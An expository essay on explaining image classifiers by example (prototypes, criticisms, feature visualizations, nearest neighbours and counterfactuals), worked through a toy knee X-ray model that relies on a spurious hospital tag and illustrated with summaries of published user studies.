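# Explaining a model by its examples: prototypes, counterfactuals and inputs it treats as equivalent

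## Examples as explanations, and the gap between a learned and an intended concept

A machine-learning classifier sorts inputs into classes, for instance knee X-rays into arthritic and healthy, by a rule it learned from labelled examples. In a neural network, that rule is spread over millions of numerical settings, so nobody can simply read it. Researchers in explainable AI therefore build explanations afterwards. Many of these are heatmaps, which colour each part of an input by its contribution to one decision. Others are inputs for a person to look at. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, define two such methods: a counterfactual explainer builds a minimally changed version of an input that flips the model's prediction, and activation maximization builds an input that pushes the score for a class as high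 as possible. Activation maximization yields one kind of prototype, an example (real or generated) that typifies a class or an internal unit of the network. Researchers also search for very different inputs that a model treats as the same.

Explaining by example may suit the way people think. *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024) lists prototypes, sets of exemplars and symbolic definitions among the forms a concept can take in people and in programs. But an auditor needs to know where a model's concept differs from the one its makers intended, and a person may not be able to tell that from a few inputs.

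### Two rules that fit the same data

Most classifiers compute a number for each class, called a score, and turn the scores into a prediction. In a two-class problem, the model predicts one class when its score reaches a threshold and the other when it does not. The *decision boundary* is the set of inputs at which the prediction switches.

The *learned concept* is the rule the model follows in sorting all possible inputs, including those nobody has tried. The *intended concept* is the rule its makers or users want it to follow, as judged by a competent person or a trusted reference. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues call such a judge an oracle in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018). If f(x) is the model's label for input x and o(x) is the oracle's, a *divergence* is any x for which f(x) ≠ o(x).

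Engineers train a model because they cannot write o down. They have to convey it through examples, and many rules can fit the same examples. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a toy task. The researchers trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using images in which stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: classify by shape, by number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by position. The network did well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes, because it had learned to classify by position. Tests on images with the original layout could not have shown which of the three rules it had learned.

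*Misgeneralization* is behaviour that fits the training data but follows an unintended rule on new inputs. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes the general form, in which two settings of the same network both score well on the training data but differ on the test data. Which of them training produces depends on the network's inductive biases (the assumptions built into its design) and on accidents such as its random starting values. The paper uses the term "goal misgeneralization" for the special case in which an agent competently pursues the wrong goal on new inputs.

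In the star task, position is a *spurious feature*, meaning that it predicts the label in the training data but isn't part of the intended concept. A real example is the hospital a chest X-ray came from. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) pooled X-rays from one hospital system where 34.2% showed pneumonia and another where 1.2% did. They found that a network could recognise the source hospital more than 99.9% of the time. Their pneumonia model ranked a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it with probability 0.931 on new X-rays from those two systems, but only 0.815 at a third.

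Whether a feature is spurious depends on what somebody wants. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines spurious correlations relative to a task: people first decide which features are relevant, and any correlation between another feature and the label is spurious, however strong it is. For example, waterbirds appear against water more often than landbirds do, but the background is relevant only if the task is to classify birds by habitat, and spurious if the task is to classify them by their own characteristics. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, surveyed how researchers use the word and found four reasons for calling a correlation spurious: it is irrelevant to the task, it fails on new data, a human would not use it, or it does harm. One reason can apply without the others. A hospital tag that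 tracked arthritis in every clinic would generalize perfectly but give a doctor no information about the knee. Irrelevance is the reason that matters for the gap between learned and intended concept, because it applies before anything has gone wrong.

### A knee X-ray classifier

*Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) opens with an engineer who receives a model for detecting knee arthritis and does not know that it relies on a hospital tag in the image. A much simplified version of that model is small enough to work out by hand. In this version, each X-ray is described by three numbers from 0 to 1: the narrowing of the joint n, the opacity of the hospital tag t, and the exposure b (how bright the whole image is).

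- Intended rule: arthritis if n ≥ 0.5.
- Model: arthritis if n + 2t − 1 ≥ 0.

The model has partly learned the intended concept, since its score rises with n, but a change in the tag moves the score twice as far as the same change in the joint. On a plot with n across and t upwards, the intended boundary is a vertical line at n = 0.5, and the model's boundary slopes from (1, 0) up to (0, 0.5). The lines cross at (0.5, 0.25). The model labels healthy knees arthritic if they fall above its own boundary and to the left of the intended one, and it misses arthritic knees that fall below its own boundary and to the right of the intended one. If X-rays were spread evenly over the plot, the two rules would disagree on 37.5% of them.

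Ordinary testing could easily miss all of this. Suppose every arthritic knee in the training data came from a clinic whose tag shows at t = 0.5, and every healthy knee from a clinic that uses no tag. The arthritic knees, which have the tag, then score n, which is never negative, while the healthy knees score n − 1, which is always negative for them. The model makes no mistakes on these data or on any new X-rays from the same two clinics. Nothing in training favors the joint, either. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* explains that models tend to rely on a spurious feature when it is easier to learn or less noisy than the relevant ones, and a printed tag is clearer than a narrowed joint.

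### Four kinds of pair

Explanations by example mostly work by comparing an input with an altered version and showing whether the prediction changed. The intended label may or may not have changed too, which gives four cases.

| What changes | Pair, as (n, t) | Model's score and prediction | Intended label | Name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | (0.4, 0.25) → (0.6, 0.25) | −0.1 → 0.1; healthy → arthritis | healthy → arthritis | |
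| Only the model's prediction | (0.2, 0) → (0.2, 0.5) | −0.8 → 0.2; healthy → arthritis | healthy → healthy | Oversensitivity |
| Only the intended label | (0.4, 0) → (0.6, 0) | −0.6 → −0.4; healthy → healthy | healthy → arthritis | Excessive invariance |
| Neither | b alone altered | no change | no change | |

A model shows *oversensitivity* when its prediction changes but the intended concept does not, and *excessive invariance* when the concept changes but its prediction does not. Jacobsen and colleagues argued that deep networks have both problems at once, and that research had concentrated on oversensitivity.

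Counterfactuals are suited to exposing oversensitivity. A counterfactual changes the prediction by construction, so if a competent viewer judges that the intended label is still the same, the model is reacting to something it should ignore. Counterfactuals cannot expose excessive invariance, because that takes a pair of inputs with the same prediction. The second input can be a metamer (a physically different input that produces the same response at a chosen stage of the model), a semifactual (an input moved towards the boundary without crossing it) or an alterfactual (an input changed as much as possible in features the model ignores). A prototype is a single input, so it has no row in the table. It can show the viewer a tag, but not what would happen if the tag were removed.

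The distinction matters in practice because reducing a model's oversensitivity can make it excessively invariant. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing only 20 pixels, and excessively invariant models still classified it as a 3. They also attacked a model proven to keep its correct answer on 87% of test digits under any change below a certain size. On digits redrawn by hand within that limit, the model agreed with human labellers 12% of the time. An auditor who looked only at counterfactuals might have missed this failure and judged the model excellent.

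The table's names apply to pairs of X-rays, not to single ones, a point Jacobsen and colleagues make in general terms. For example, the model wrongly labels (0.2, 0.5) arthritic. This error looks like oversensitivity to the tag when the X-ray is paired with (0.2, 0), but like excessive invariance to the joint when it is paired with (0.6, 0.5), a truly arthritic knee that the model also labels arthritic. If the model's and the oracle's labels both change across a pair, or both stay the same, that is little evidence that the model is right. Changing b at (0.2, 0.5) changes neither label, yet the model is wrong both times.

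### What has to go right

For an example to reveal a divergence to somebody, five things must hold:

1. The example is true to the model: the model really does behave this way, on this input and for this reason.
2. The example isolates what matters, so that nothing else of importance varies with it.
3. The viewer notices the thing that matters.
4. The viewer generalizes from it correctly to other inputs.
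5. The viewer sees that the resulting rule departs from the intended concept.

Suppose a doctor compares (0.2, 0) with (0.2, 0.5). The first premise fails if the *generator*, the separate model that draws the altered X-ray, also smudged the joint and the smudge changed the prediction. The second fails if exposure rose along with the tag, because she then can't tell which of them flipped the prediction. The third fails if she never looks at the corner of the image, and the fourth if she concludes that any bright mark would have the same effect. The fifth fails if she understands the model but approves of it, because she thinks the tag marks an orthopaedic ward and a sensible model should take account of it. Adebayo and colleagues concede that deciding that a signal is spurious ultimately requires domain expertise.

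Small chances of failure add up quickly along such a chain. If each of the five premises held 90% of the time, given the ones before it, all five would hold about 59% of the time.

Most technical work on explanations addresses the first premise, but there is some evidence that meeting it is not enough. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to predict how a simulated classifier would label curves, with highlighting meant to show which stretches the classifier used. They varied how much of the highlighting was accurate, from 100% down to 55%. People's predictions were worse when accuracy was 70% or less, but even with completely accurate highlighting, only some participants predicted well above chance. These explanations were similar to heatmaps and did not use examples, though I see no reason why the later premises should be easier to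 meet with examples.

The fifth premise may also fail. In *When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (2025), participants judged an AI from sets of images that illustrated its concepts. Some sets were imprecise in a harmless way, because the AI had generalized over a feature of little relevance, and others reflected a systematic mistake about that feature. Participants did not distinguish between the two kinds of set, possibly because they overlooked the feature altogether. In that case, the third premise would have failed instead.

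### Three measures of success

Researchers have tested whether explanations work by setting people three rather different tasks.

The most common test of an explanation is whether it helps people predict the model's output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, call a model simulatable when a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs, and they test this in two ways. In forward simulation, people predict the model's output for a new input. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, the model's output and an explanation, then predict the output for an edited version of the input. Hase and Bansal also balanced their test items between cases the model got right and cases it got wrong, because otherwise participants who only knew the correct answers would appear to understand the model.

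People can also name the features the model uses, or diagnose a flaw in it. To test diagnosis, Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 participants how likely they were, on a five-point scale, to recommend a model for deployment, and why.

The knee classifier shows that a person can succeed at one of the three and fail at another. Someone who sees only X-rays from the two training clinics and believes that the model goes by the joint will predict every output correctly, but will have named the wrong rule and will find no flaw. The doctor who approved of the tag named a feature correctly but missed the problem. A third viewer might see the label of a single healthy knee change to arthritis when the tag appears, and rightly refuse to deploy the model without knowing how it would label the next hundred X-rays. Baer and colleagues observed the first case in their exploratory analysis: some participants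 predicted the classifier's decisions accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what it had used.

Satisfaction with an explanation is different from these three, although it is the easiest to ask about. Hase and Bansal found no sign that users' quality ratings predicted how much an explanation helped them. A composite of four methods was among the highest rated but did not clearly improve users' predictions. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reports that users were content with placebic explanations, which have the form of an explanation but no useful content, and that satisfaction correlated only weakly with test performance. *Features of Explainability* (2022) notes that people tend to rate counterfactuals favourably while the evidence on objective measures is mixed, and that people generally overestimate how well they understand complicated mechanisms. In the experiment by Baer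 and colleagues, self-ratings did track predictive accuracy in the one condition where explanations were fully correct, but users outside a laboratory generally cannot check whether the explanations they receive are correct.

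## Prototypes and other typical examples

The obvious example to show someone is a typical one. A typical arthritic knee could be one that resembles most arthritic knees in the data or one to which the model gives a very high arthritis score, and methods differ in which kind they produce. Some methods select data points that summarize a class, some build prototypes into the network, some search existing inputs for close matches or strong responses, and some synthesize a new input.

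### Selecting examples that summarize a class

*Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!* (Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, 2016) introduced MMD-critic, which picks prototypes to represent a dataset, then picks *criticisms*, data points that the prototypes represent badly.

The method needs a kernel, a function k(x, y) that measures how alike two inputs are. A common choice equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses the kernel to measure how badly a set of prototypes matches the dataset:

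MMD² = (average similarity within the dataset) − 2 × (average similarity between dataset and prototypes) + (average similarity within the prototypes)

The first term is fixed, so making the total small means choosing prototypes that resemble many data points but not one another. MMD-critic adds prototypes one at a time, each time choosing the data point that lowers the total most. Jitkrittum (2017) explains in *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!*, a slide presentation on the paper, that with suitable kernels this shortcut achieves at least 63% of the best possible score.

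To find criticisms, the method computes a *witness function* at each data point x:

f(x) = (average similarity of x to the dataset) − (average similarity of x to the prototypes)

Inputs like x are more common in the data than among the prototypes if f(x) is well above zero, and rarer if it is well below. MMD-critic picks the points where f is furthest from zero, with a bonus for variety.

Kim, Khanna and Koyejo asked four people to assign new animal photographs to one of six groups, such as red fox or kit fox. Participants were right 87.5% of the time when they saw prototypes and criticisms of each group, 75% with prototypes alone, 55% with randomly chosen images, and 56% with a much larger set of raw images. Four people are too few to establish that criticisms add anything to prototypes, and Jitkrittum also questions the sample size. The task tested people's understanding of groups of photographs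 rather than of a model.

### Why typical knees hide the tag

Suppose a doctor sees two typical X-rays with the model's labels and wants to know which rule the model follows. One shows an arthritic knee from a clinic that prints a fully opaque tag, (0.8, 1). The other shows a healthy knee from a clinic that uses no tag, (0.2, 0).

| X-ray (n, t) | Intended rule: n ≥ 0.5 | Tag-only rule: t ≥ 0.5 | Model's rule: n + 2t − 1 ≥ 0 |
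|---|---|---|---|
| Typical arthritic knee (0.8, 1) | arthritis | arthritis | arthritis |
| Typical healthy knee (0.2, 0) | healthy | healthy | healthy |
| Healthy knee with a tag (0.2, 1) | healthy | arthritis | arthritis |
| Arthritic knee with a faint tag (0.8, 0.2) | arthritis | healthy | arthritis |

All three rules give the two typical knees the same labels, so these examples can't help the doctor choose among the rules, even if she uses strict Bayesian inference. More typical knees would not help either, because the tag and the label go together in the typical members of a class. She will probably settle on the joint, because that is what she would use herself.

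The atypical knees in the last two rows do distinguish the rules. The healthy knee with a tag eliminates the intended rule, and the arthritic knee with a faint tag eliminates the tag-only rule.

Criticisms can supply such cases. For example, an archive might have 45% of its X-rays at (0.8, 1), 45% at (0.2, 0) and 10% at (0.2, 1), the healthy knees with a tag, and the kernel might count only identical X-rays as similar. With two prototypes to pick, MMD-critic picks one of each common kind. The witness function is 0.45 − 0.5 = −0.05 at each prototype and 0.10 − 0 = 0.10 at a healthy knee with a tag. The second value is further from zero, so MMD-critic picks that knee as the criticism, and the doctor sees a healthy knee that the model labels arthritic.

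This works only if the archive contains a healthy knee with a tag. In the training data from the two original clinics, every tagged knee is arthritic, so no selection method can find a counterexample there. MMD-critic also doesn't use the model, so the unusual knees it finds may not be ones the model gets wrong. If the archive has many harmless oddities, such as knees with metal implants, MMD-critic might select those instead of the healthy knee with a tag.

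### Prototypes inside the network

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, took a different approach and made the prototypes part of the classifier. Their network, ProtoPNet, identifies bird species from photographs. Its early layers convert a photograph into a 7 × 7 grid of vectors (lists of numbers), each describing one region. The network also stores 10 prototype vectors for each of 200 species. It compares every prototype p with every region z and keeps the best match:

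similarity = the largest value, over all regions z, of log[(‖z − p‖² + 1) / (‖z − p‖² + ε)]

Here ‖z − p‖² is the squared distance between the vectors z and p, and ε is a tiny positive number. If ε is 0.0001, an exact match scores 9.2, a squared distance of 1 scores 0.69, and a very distant region scores almost 0. The score for a species is a weighted sum of these similarities. In one photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the bird's head scored 6.499 against a prototype head of that species, and its wing scored 4.392 against a prototype wing.

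Each prototype is a vector, which people cannot view directly, so training replaces it with the nearest region vector from a training photograph of the same species. The network can then display the matching patch of that photograph. With prototypes, the network is at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the same network without them.

Chen and colleagues point out that the network uses these prototypes to classify, whereas prototypes that researchers extract from an ordinary network afterwards may not be faithful to its decisions. This largely establishes the first of the five premises, that an example is true to the model. However, the viewer sees a patch of a photograph while the network computes with a vector, so she has to guess which properties of the patch the vector encodes.

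*This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments that show how wrong that guess can be. In one, the researchers added imperceptible noise to bird photographs that ProtoPNet classified correctly. They aimed to make a prototype that had matched one part of the bird, such as its head, match an arbitrary other part, such as its stomach, even more strongly. This worked for at least one of the five best-matching prototypes in 99.5% of test photographs with one version of the network and 93% with another. Training the networks to resist such noise cut the success rates to 34% and 27%, but also cut accuracy by about 20 percentage points.

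The other experiment matters more here because nobody adds hostile noise to ordinary X-rays. The researchers applied heavy JPEG compression to the photographs of 100 of the 200 species, leaving traces that people barely notice. The compression plays much the same role as the hospital tag. Three networks trained on these data scored 80% to 82% on test photographs with the same pattern of compression but only 45% to 50% on the uncompressed originals, so they had come to depend on the compression. Their explanations still showed matching bird parts and gave no sign of this. A viewer who saw a bird's head beside a similar one would have concluded that the network recognized heads.

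The remedy was simple because the researchers had introduced the problem themselves and knew its cause. When they compressed training photographs of all species at random, accuracy was between 74% and 78% on both test sets.

More recent prototype networks have the same weakness. In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) studied ProtoViT, a successor to ProtoPNet built on a newer type of image network. They replaced every prototype in trained bird classifiers with the closest match from a collection of car photographs, then adjusted the final layer. The best version still identified 85.7% of birds correctly, down from 87.2% with bird prototypes. A smaller version fell from 84.5% to 77.8%. The explanations now matched a bird's eye with a headlight and black wings with black car doors.

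This was deliberate tampering by people with full access to the model, so it doesn't prove that untampered prototypes mislead. But it shows that a bird patch and a car patch can function almost identically inside the network, which makes the content of a patch weak evidence about the feature the network responds to. Baniecki and Biecek argue that ordinary bird prototypes seem more informative only because viewers notice a resemblance and assume it is the reason for the prediction, a form of confirmation bias.

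### Prototype explanations of wrong predictions

Confirmation bias of this kind appears in experiments with people. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested four explanation methods with nearly 1,000 participants: two kinds of heatmap, ProtoPNet, and ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree. In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and rated how confident they were that the prediction was correct. In the other, they saw four predictions for the same image, each with an explanation, and had to pick the correct one. The researchers hid the class names so that participants would have to rely on the explanations.

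Participants found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. When they had to choose among four options, they were right about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Both figures are for visual explanations in general, not for prototypes alone. For the two prototype methods, participants also rated how similar the matched patches were, and their ratings differed from the models' scores.

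The participants were not bird experts, and without class names they could hardly compare the model's rule with the intended one. An ornithologist might have done better. Still, the gap between the two tasks suggests that people look for reasons to agree with an explanation when they see only one, and that showing several at once at least makes them compare.

### Nearest neighbours and most-activating inputs

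A simpler way to get examples is to search existing inputs. To explain one prediction, a program can retrieve the stored cases nearest to the input, or rank training examples by their influence on the prediction.

How much the doctor can learn from a neighbour depends on the case she asks about. In the original training data, arthritic knees have a tag at t = 0.5 and healthy knees have none. Suppose distance is measured by the model's score, and she asks about a new healthy knee with a tag, (0.2, 0.5), which scores 0.2. The arthritic training knee (0.6, 0.5) scores 0.6 and the healthy training knee (0.2, 0) scores −0.8, so the program retrieves the arthritic one. The two knees she sees have very different joints but the same tag, which strongly hints that the model relies on the tag. If she had asked about an arthritic knee, the program would have shown her another arthritic knee with a tag,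 and she would have learned nothing.

Researchers who want to understand a unit inside a network usually look at the inputs that activate it most. They run a large dataset through the network, record how strongly the unit responds to each input, and look for a pattern in the top ten or so. Salient ImageNet, a dataset for studying spurious features in photographs, was built using such images.

A clear pattern in the examples that most activate a unit may reflect the dataset rather than the unit. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) shows this for a unit in the last layer of BERT, a language model from 2018. Among questions from Quora, the sentences that most activated the unit were about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, they described events and began with a date. Among sentences from novels, they were about people taking out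 objects such as a document or a walkie-talkie. Anyone who used only one of these collections would have reached a clear but wrong account of the unit.

To check how common this was, two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set contained top-activating or random sentences. Both found a pattern in 80% of the top-activating sets, which came from 25 randomly chosen units, but in only 14% of the sets of random sentences. Each unit showed an average of 2.5 different patterns across four collections of text. Random directions in the model's internal space, which don't correspond to any unit, produced patterns about as often as units did (82%).

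Part of the explanation is that BERT places similar sentences close together, and each dataset occupies its own region of the internal space. The most extreme sentences from a dataset in any direction tend to lie near each other, so they have something in common. The unit may respond to a different feature in other datasets, so Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing any interpretation on several of them.

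That advice would help with the knee classifier. In the original training data, the highest-scoring knee has the most narrowed joint and a tag like every other arthritic knee's, so it fits the intended rule. In an archive of healthy knees from many clinics, the narrowing n is always below 0.5, while the tag's opacity t can be anything from 0 to 1. Because the tag counts double in the score, the highest-scoring knees there would mostly have very opaque tags. A doctor who saw that these healthy knees had nothing in common but a tag would have good reason to suspect that the classifier was relying on it.

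### Synthesized prototypes

Activation maximization creates an image instead of selecting one from a collection. It starts from noise or a blank image, calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the score of a unit or class, changes the pixels to raise that score, and repeats. Researchers call the resulting pictures *feature visualizations*.

In the toy case, this process works better than any search for typical knees. Starting from (0, 0), it ends at (1, 1), a severely narrowed joint with an opaque tag, because the model's score rises with both n and t. It would end at (1, 0) if the model scored X-rays by the joint alone, and at (0, 1) if the model used only the tag. Each rule yields a different picture because the process can change the joint and the tag independently. However, the picture does not show that the tag counts twice as much as the joint.

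On real networks, plain activation maximization produces noisy images, so developers add constraints that favour natural-looking ones. These constraints can reintroduce the original problem. For example, a constraint that favoured realistic X-rays from the two training clinics would put a tag in every image of an arthritic knee, whether or not the model used the tag.

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested whether such pictures help people. Participants saw reference images for a unit in an image classifier and decided which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. The references were either synthesized images or real photographs. In the main experiment, some of them activated the unit very strongly and others very weakly.

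The ten participants in that experiment chose correctly 82% of the time with synthesized references and 92% with real photographs, where chance was 50%. They were also faster and more confident with the photographs. In a second experiment with 23 people, experts did no better than lay participants, and the amount of information made a large difference:

| References shown | Real photographs | Synthesized images |
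|---|---|---|
| One strongly activating image | 73% | 64% |
| Nine strongly and nine weakly activating images | 91% | 72% |

Borowski and colleagues had expected the photographs to be only a baseline. The photographs arguably had an unfair advantage because the test images were photographs too, but people usually want to know how a model will treat natural inputs. A more serious limitation is that the test images came from the extremes of the unit's range, which made the task about as easy as possible. As with the knee classifier, people can also predict accurately while believing in the wrong rule if two features always appear together in the photographs. A synthesized image could then be the better clue, even though synthesized images came second in this experiment.

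### From typical cases to comparisons

In 2019, Cai and colleagues compared two kinds of example for a program that recognizes sketches. Normative examples are typical drawings of the object the user was trying to draw, while comparative examples are similar-looking drawings of other objects. *Comparables XAI* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports that comparative examples revealed the AI's limitations more effectively. This makes sense because a drawing from another class that the program finds similar shows which differences the program misses, while a typical drawing only confirms what the class looks like.

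Two real cases usually differ in several ways, though, so comparing them rarely shows which differences matter. Zhang and colleagues borrowed a solution from estate agents, who value a house by taking the price of a similar one and adjusting it for each difference. Their method changes one feature of the comparison case at a time until it matches the target case, and shows how much each change moves the model's estimate. In one example, the comparison house sold for $600,000. Reducing its living area to match the target lowers the estimate by $76,800, improving its condition adds $2,800, and moving it slightly closer to the city centre adds $44,800, for a final estimate of about $570,700.

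In a test of the method, 330 people estimated house prices or salaries with the help of an AI. Those who saw step-by-step adjustments made smaller errors and gave narrower ranges than those who saw unadjusted cases, cases with a linear regression, or cases with simpler adjustments. A second comparison case reduced errors, but a fourth increased them. Participants were estimating true prices and salaries, so the result does not show that they could have found a flaw in the model. One property professional also objected that the intermediate houses do not exist and have no real price. This matters less to someone auditing an X-ray classifier, who can run the model on any altered image, as long as a doctor can still judge the right label.

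The doctor can learn from the two typical knees by using the same procedure. She starts with the healthy knee, (0.2, 0), which has a score of −0.8. Adding the tag raises the score by 2 to 1.2 and changes the prediction to arthritis, although the joint is as healthy as before. Narrowing the joint to 0.8 then adds only 0.6. If she narrows the joint first, the score rises only to −0.2, and the model still labels a plainly arthritic knee healthy until she adds the tag.

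## Counterfactuals: the smallest change that flips a prediction

The doctor can compare two knees one feature at a time because three numbers describe each X-ray. A real X-ray may have a million pixels, so she needs a program to find the change that matters. Counterfactual methods search for the smallest change that flips the prediction.

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed telling people affected by automated decisions what small change would have altered the outcome. Someone refused a loan on an income of £30,000 might learn that £45,000 would have been enough, which can help them decide what to change or whether to complain. An auditor can use the same search to look for changes that flip the decision but shouldn't.

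### The objective

Wachter and colleagues look for the altered input x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the original input, f(x′) is the model's score for the altered input, y′ is the target score, and d is a measure of distance. The first term is zero when the altered input's score equals the target and grows with the gap between them. The second term grows with the size of the change to the input. The number λ sets the weight of the first term relative to the second. In practice, the program finds the best x′ for a small λ, raises λ, and repeats until the score is close enough to the target. The model's weights stay fixed throughout.

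The healthy knee (0.2, 0) scores −0.8, and the target is 0, the lowest score that the model labels arthritis. Exposure can stay as it is, since changing it adds distance without changing the score. The squared distance d is then the sum of the squared changes in n and t. With λ = 1, the best altered knee is about (0.33, 0.27), which scores −0.13. With λ = 10, it is about (0.357, 0.314), which scores −0.016. As λ grows, the solution approaches (0.36, 0.32), where the score is exactly 0 and the prediction flips. No finite λ reaches this point, so a program has to accept a score slightly below 0 or set the target slightly above it.

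For a linear score there is a shortcut. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, give the change as

(m / ‖w‖²) · w

where w is the list of weights, ‖w‖² is the sum of their squares, and m is the target score minus the current one. For the knee, w = (1, 2), ‖w‖² = 5 and m = 0.8. The change is therefore 0.16 × (1, 2) = (0.16, 0.32), which again leads to (0.36, 0.32).

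### How the distance measure decides what the doctor sees

Squared distance favours small changes to several features over a large change to one. Adding up the absolute changes gives a different answer:

| Altered knee (n, t) | What changed | Squared distance | Sum of absolute changes | Intended label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.36, 0.32) | joint and tag | **0.128** | 0.48 | healthy |
| (0.2, 0.4) | tag only | 0.16 | **0.40** | healthy |
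| (1, 0) | joint only | 0.64 | 0.80 | arthritis |

The smallest value in each distance column is in bold. When distance is the sum of absolute changes, the nearest flip changes only the tag, because the tag counts double in the score.

Both of the nearest knees are *false counterfactuals*, meaning that the model's prediction flips although the intended label stays healthy. The one at (0.2, 0.4) is more useful to the doctor because the joint is unchanged, so only the tag can be responsible for the flip. The one at (0.36, 0.32) has a slightly narrower joint as well as a tag, so she could easily conclude that the model overreacts to mild narrowing.

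Wachter and colleagues recommend refining the second measure by dividing each absolute change by the feature's median absolute deviation, which is the typical distance between a data point and the median. A given change then counts for less in a feature that varies more. This makes sense when features have different units, but it could hide the tag's influence. Suppose most clinics in an archive print very faint tags, so that the deviation is 0.05 for the tag and 0.2 for the joint. The distance to a flip is now 0.4 / 0.05 = 8 if only the tag changes and 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 if only the joint changes. The nearest flip becomes (1, 0), a severely narrowed joint with no tag, and the doctor sees a model that appears to work. If more than half of the X-rays had no tag at all, the tag's deviation would be zero and the formula would rule out any change to it.

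The same paper shows on real data how much the choice of distance measure matters. The researchers trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade-point average and entrance exam score, then searched for the smallest change that would give a student an average prediction. With plain squared distance, the search changed race, which the data code as 0 or 1, to values such as 0.3 and −0.4. When the researchers restricted race to 0 or 1, the search raised one student's grade-point average from 2.7 to 8.4. Grade-point averages span a much narrower range than exam scores, so even large changes to them added little to the distance.

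With the recommended measure, grade-point averages stayed the same and the explanations became readable. For example, the network would have predicted an average result for one Black student with an exam score of 28 if the score had been 33.5 and the student had been white. The counterfactuals for both Black students in the sample changed their race, while those for the three white students changed only the exam score. Anyone who saw only the white students' explanations could not have told from them that the network used race. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves a feature unchanged is no evidence that the feature was irrelevant. By the same reasoning, (1, 0) does not show that the knee classifier ignores the tag.

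### Five properties and their conflicts

Researchers usually want a counterfactual to have several properties:

- **Validity:** the model's prediction really flips.
- **Minimality:** the total change is as small as possible.
- **Sparsity:** only a few features change.
- **Plausibility:** the altered input could occur in reality.
- **Diversity:** a set of counterfactuals for one input shows different ways to flip the prediction.

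Minimality conflicts with sparsity in the knee example, where the nearest flip by squared distance changes two features and a slightly more distant one changes only the tag. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, describe a similar conflict for a photograph of a face near the boundary between "smiling" and "serious". Faint changes to a combination of unrelated pixels can flip the prediction, but a decisive change to the mouth would be easier to understand. They therefore prefer sparsity in meaningful features to a minimal change in pixels.

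The smallest change that flips a prediction is also easily undone, because it puts the input exactly on the model's decision boundary. If saving the altered X-ray fades the tag from 0.32 to 0.31, the model labels the knee healthy again.

The conflict between plausibility and the auditor's purpose is more serious. Wachter and colleagues argue that it is at least as important for a counterfactual to come from a possible world as to be close to the original. This is good advice for a loan applicant, who can't act on an impossible change. But a program that only accepted counterfactuals that resemble the data from the two original clinics would reject (0.2, 0.4), the most informative knee in the table, because no healthy knee in that data has a tag. It might return (0.6, 0.5) instead, which really is arthritic, so the doctor would see nothing wrong.

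Diversity conflicts with minimality too, because at most a few counterfactuals can tie for closest. Wachter and colleagues get variety by restarting the search from random points and keeping the different solutions it finds. This would not help with the knee classifier, where the search under squared distance has only one solution. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, adds that equally good counterfactuals for one prediction may be incompatible, and regards how many to show, and which, as an open problem. Disagreement can be useful to an auditor. For example, a doctor who sees both (0.2, 0.4) and (1, 0) learns that the model uses both features and that changing the tag alone flips the prediction with half as large a change as the other feature needs.

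### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, usually too slightly for people to notice, so that a model gets it wrong. Attackers find such inputs by solving much the same problem as Wachter and colleagues, who call an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name".

The search produces invisible changes in images because tiny changes to many pixels add up. Suppose a linear classifier takes 10,000 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, and gives an image a score of −0.8. The squared weights add up to 1, so the formula from Pawelczyk and colleagues changes each pixel by 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008. Nobody would see a change of less than a hundredth of the brightness range, but 10,000 of them raise the score to 0. Measuring distance by the sum of absolute changes doesn't solve the problem. Under that measure,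 the faint change to every pixel is exactly as large as switching 80 scattered pixels from black to white or white to black, and neither would mean anything to a viewer.

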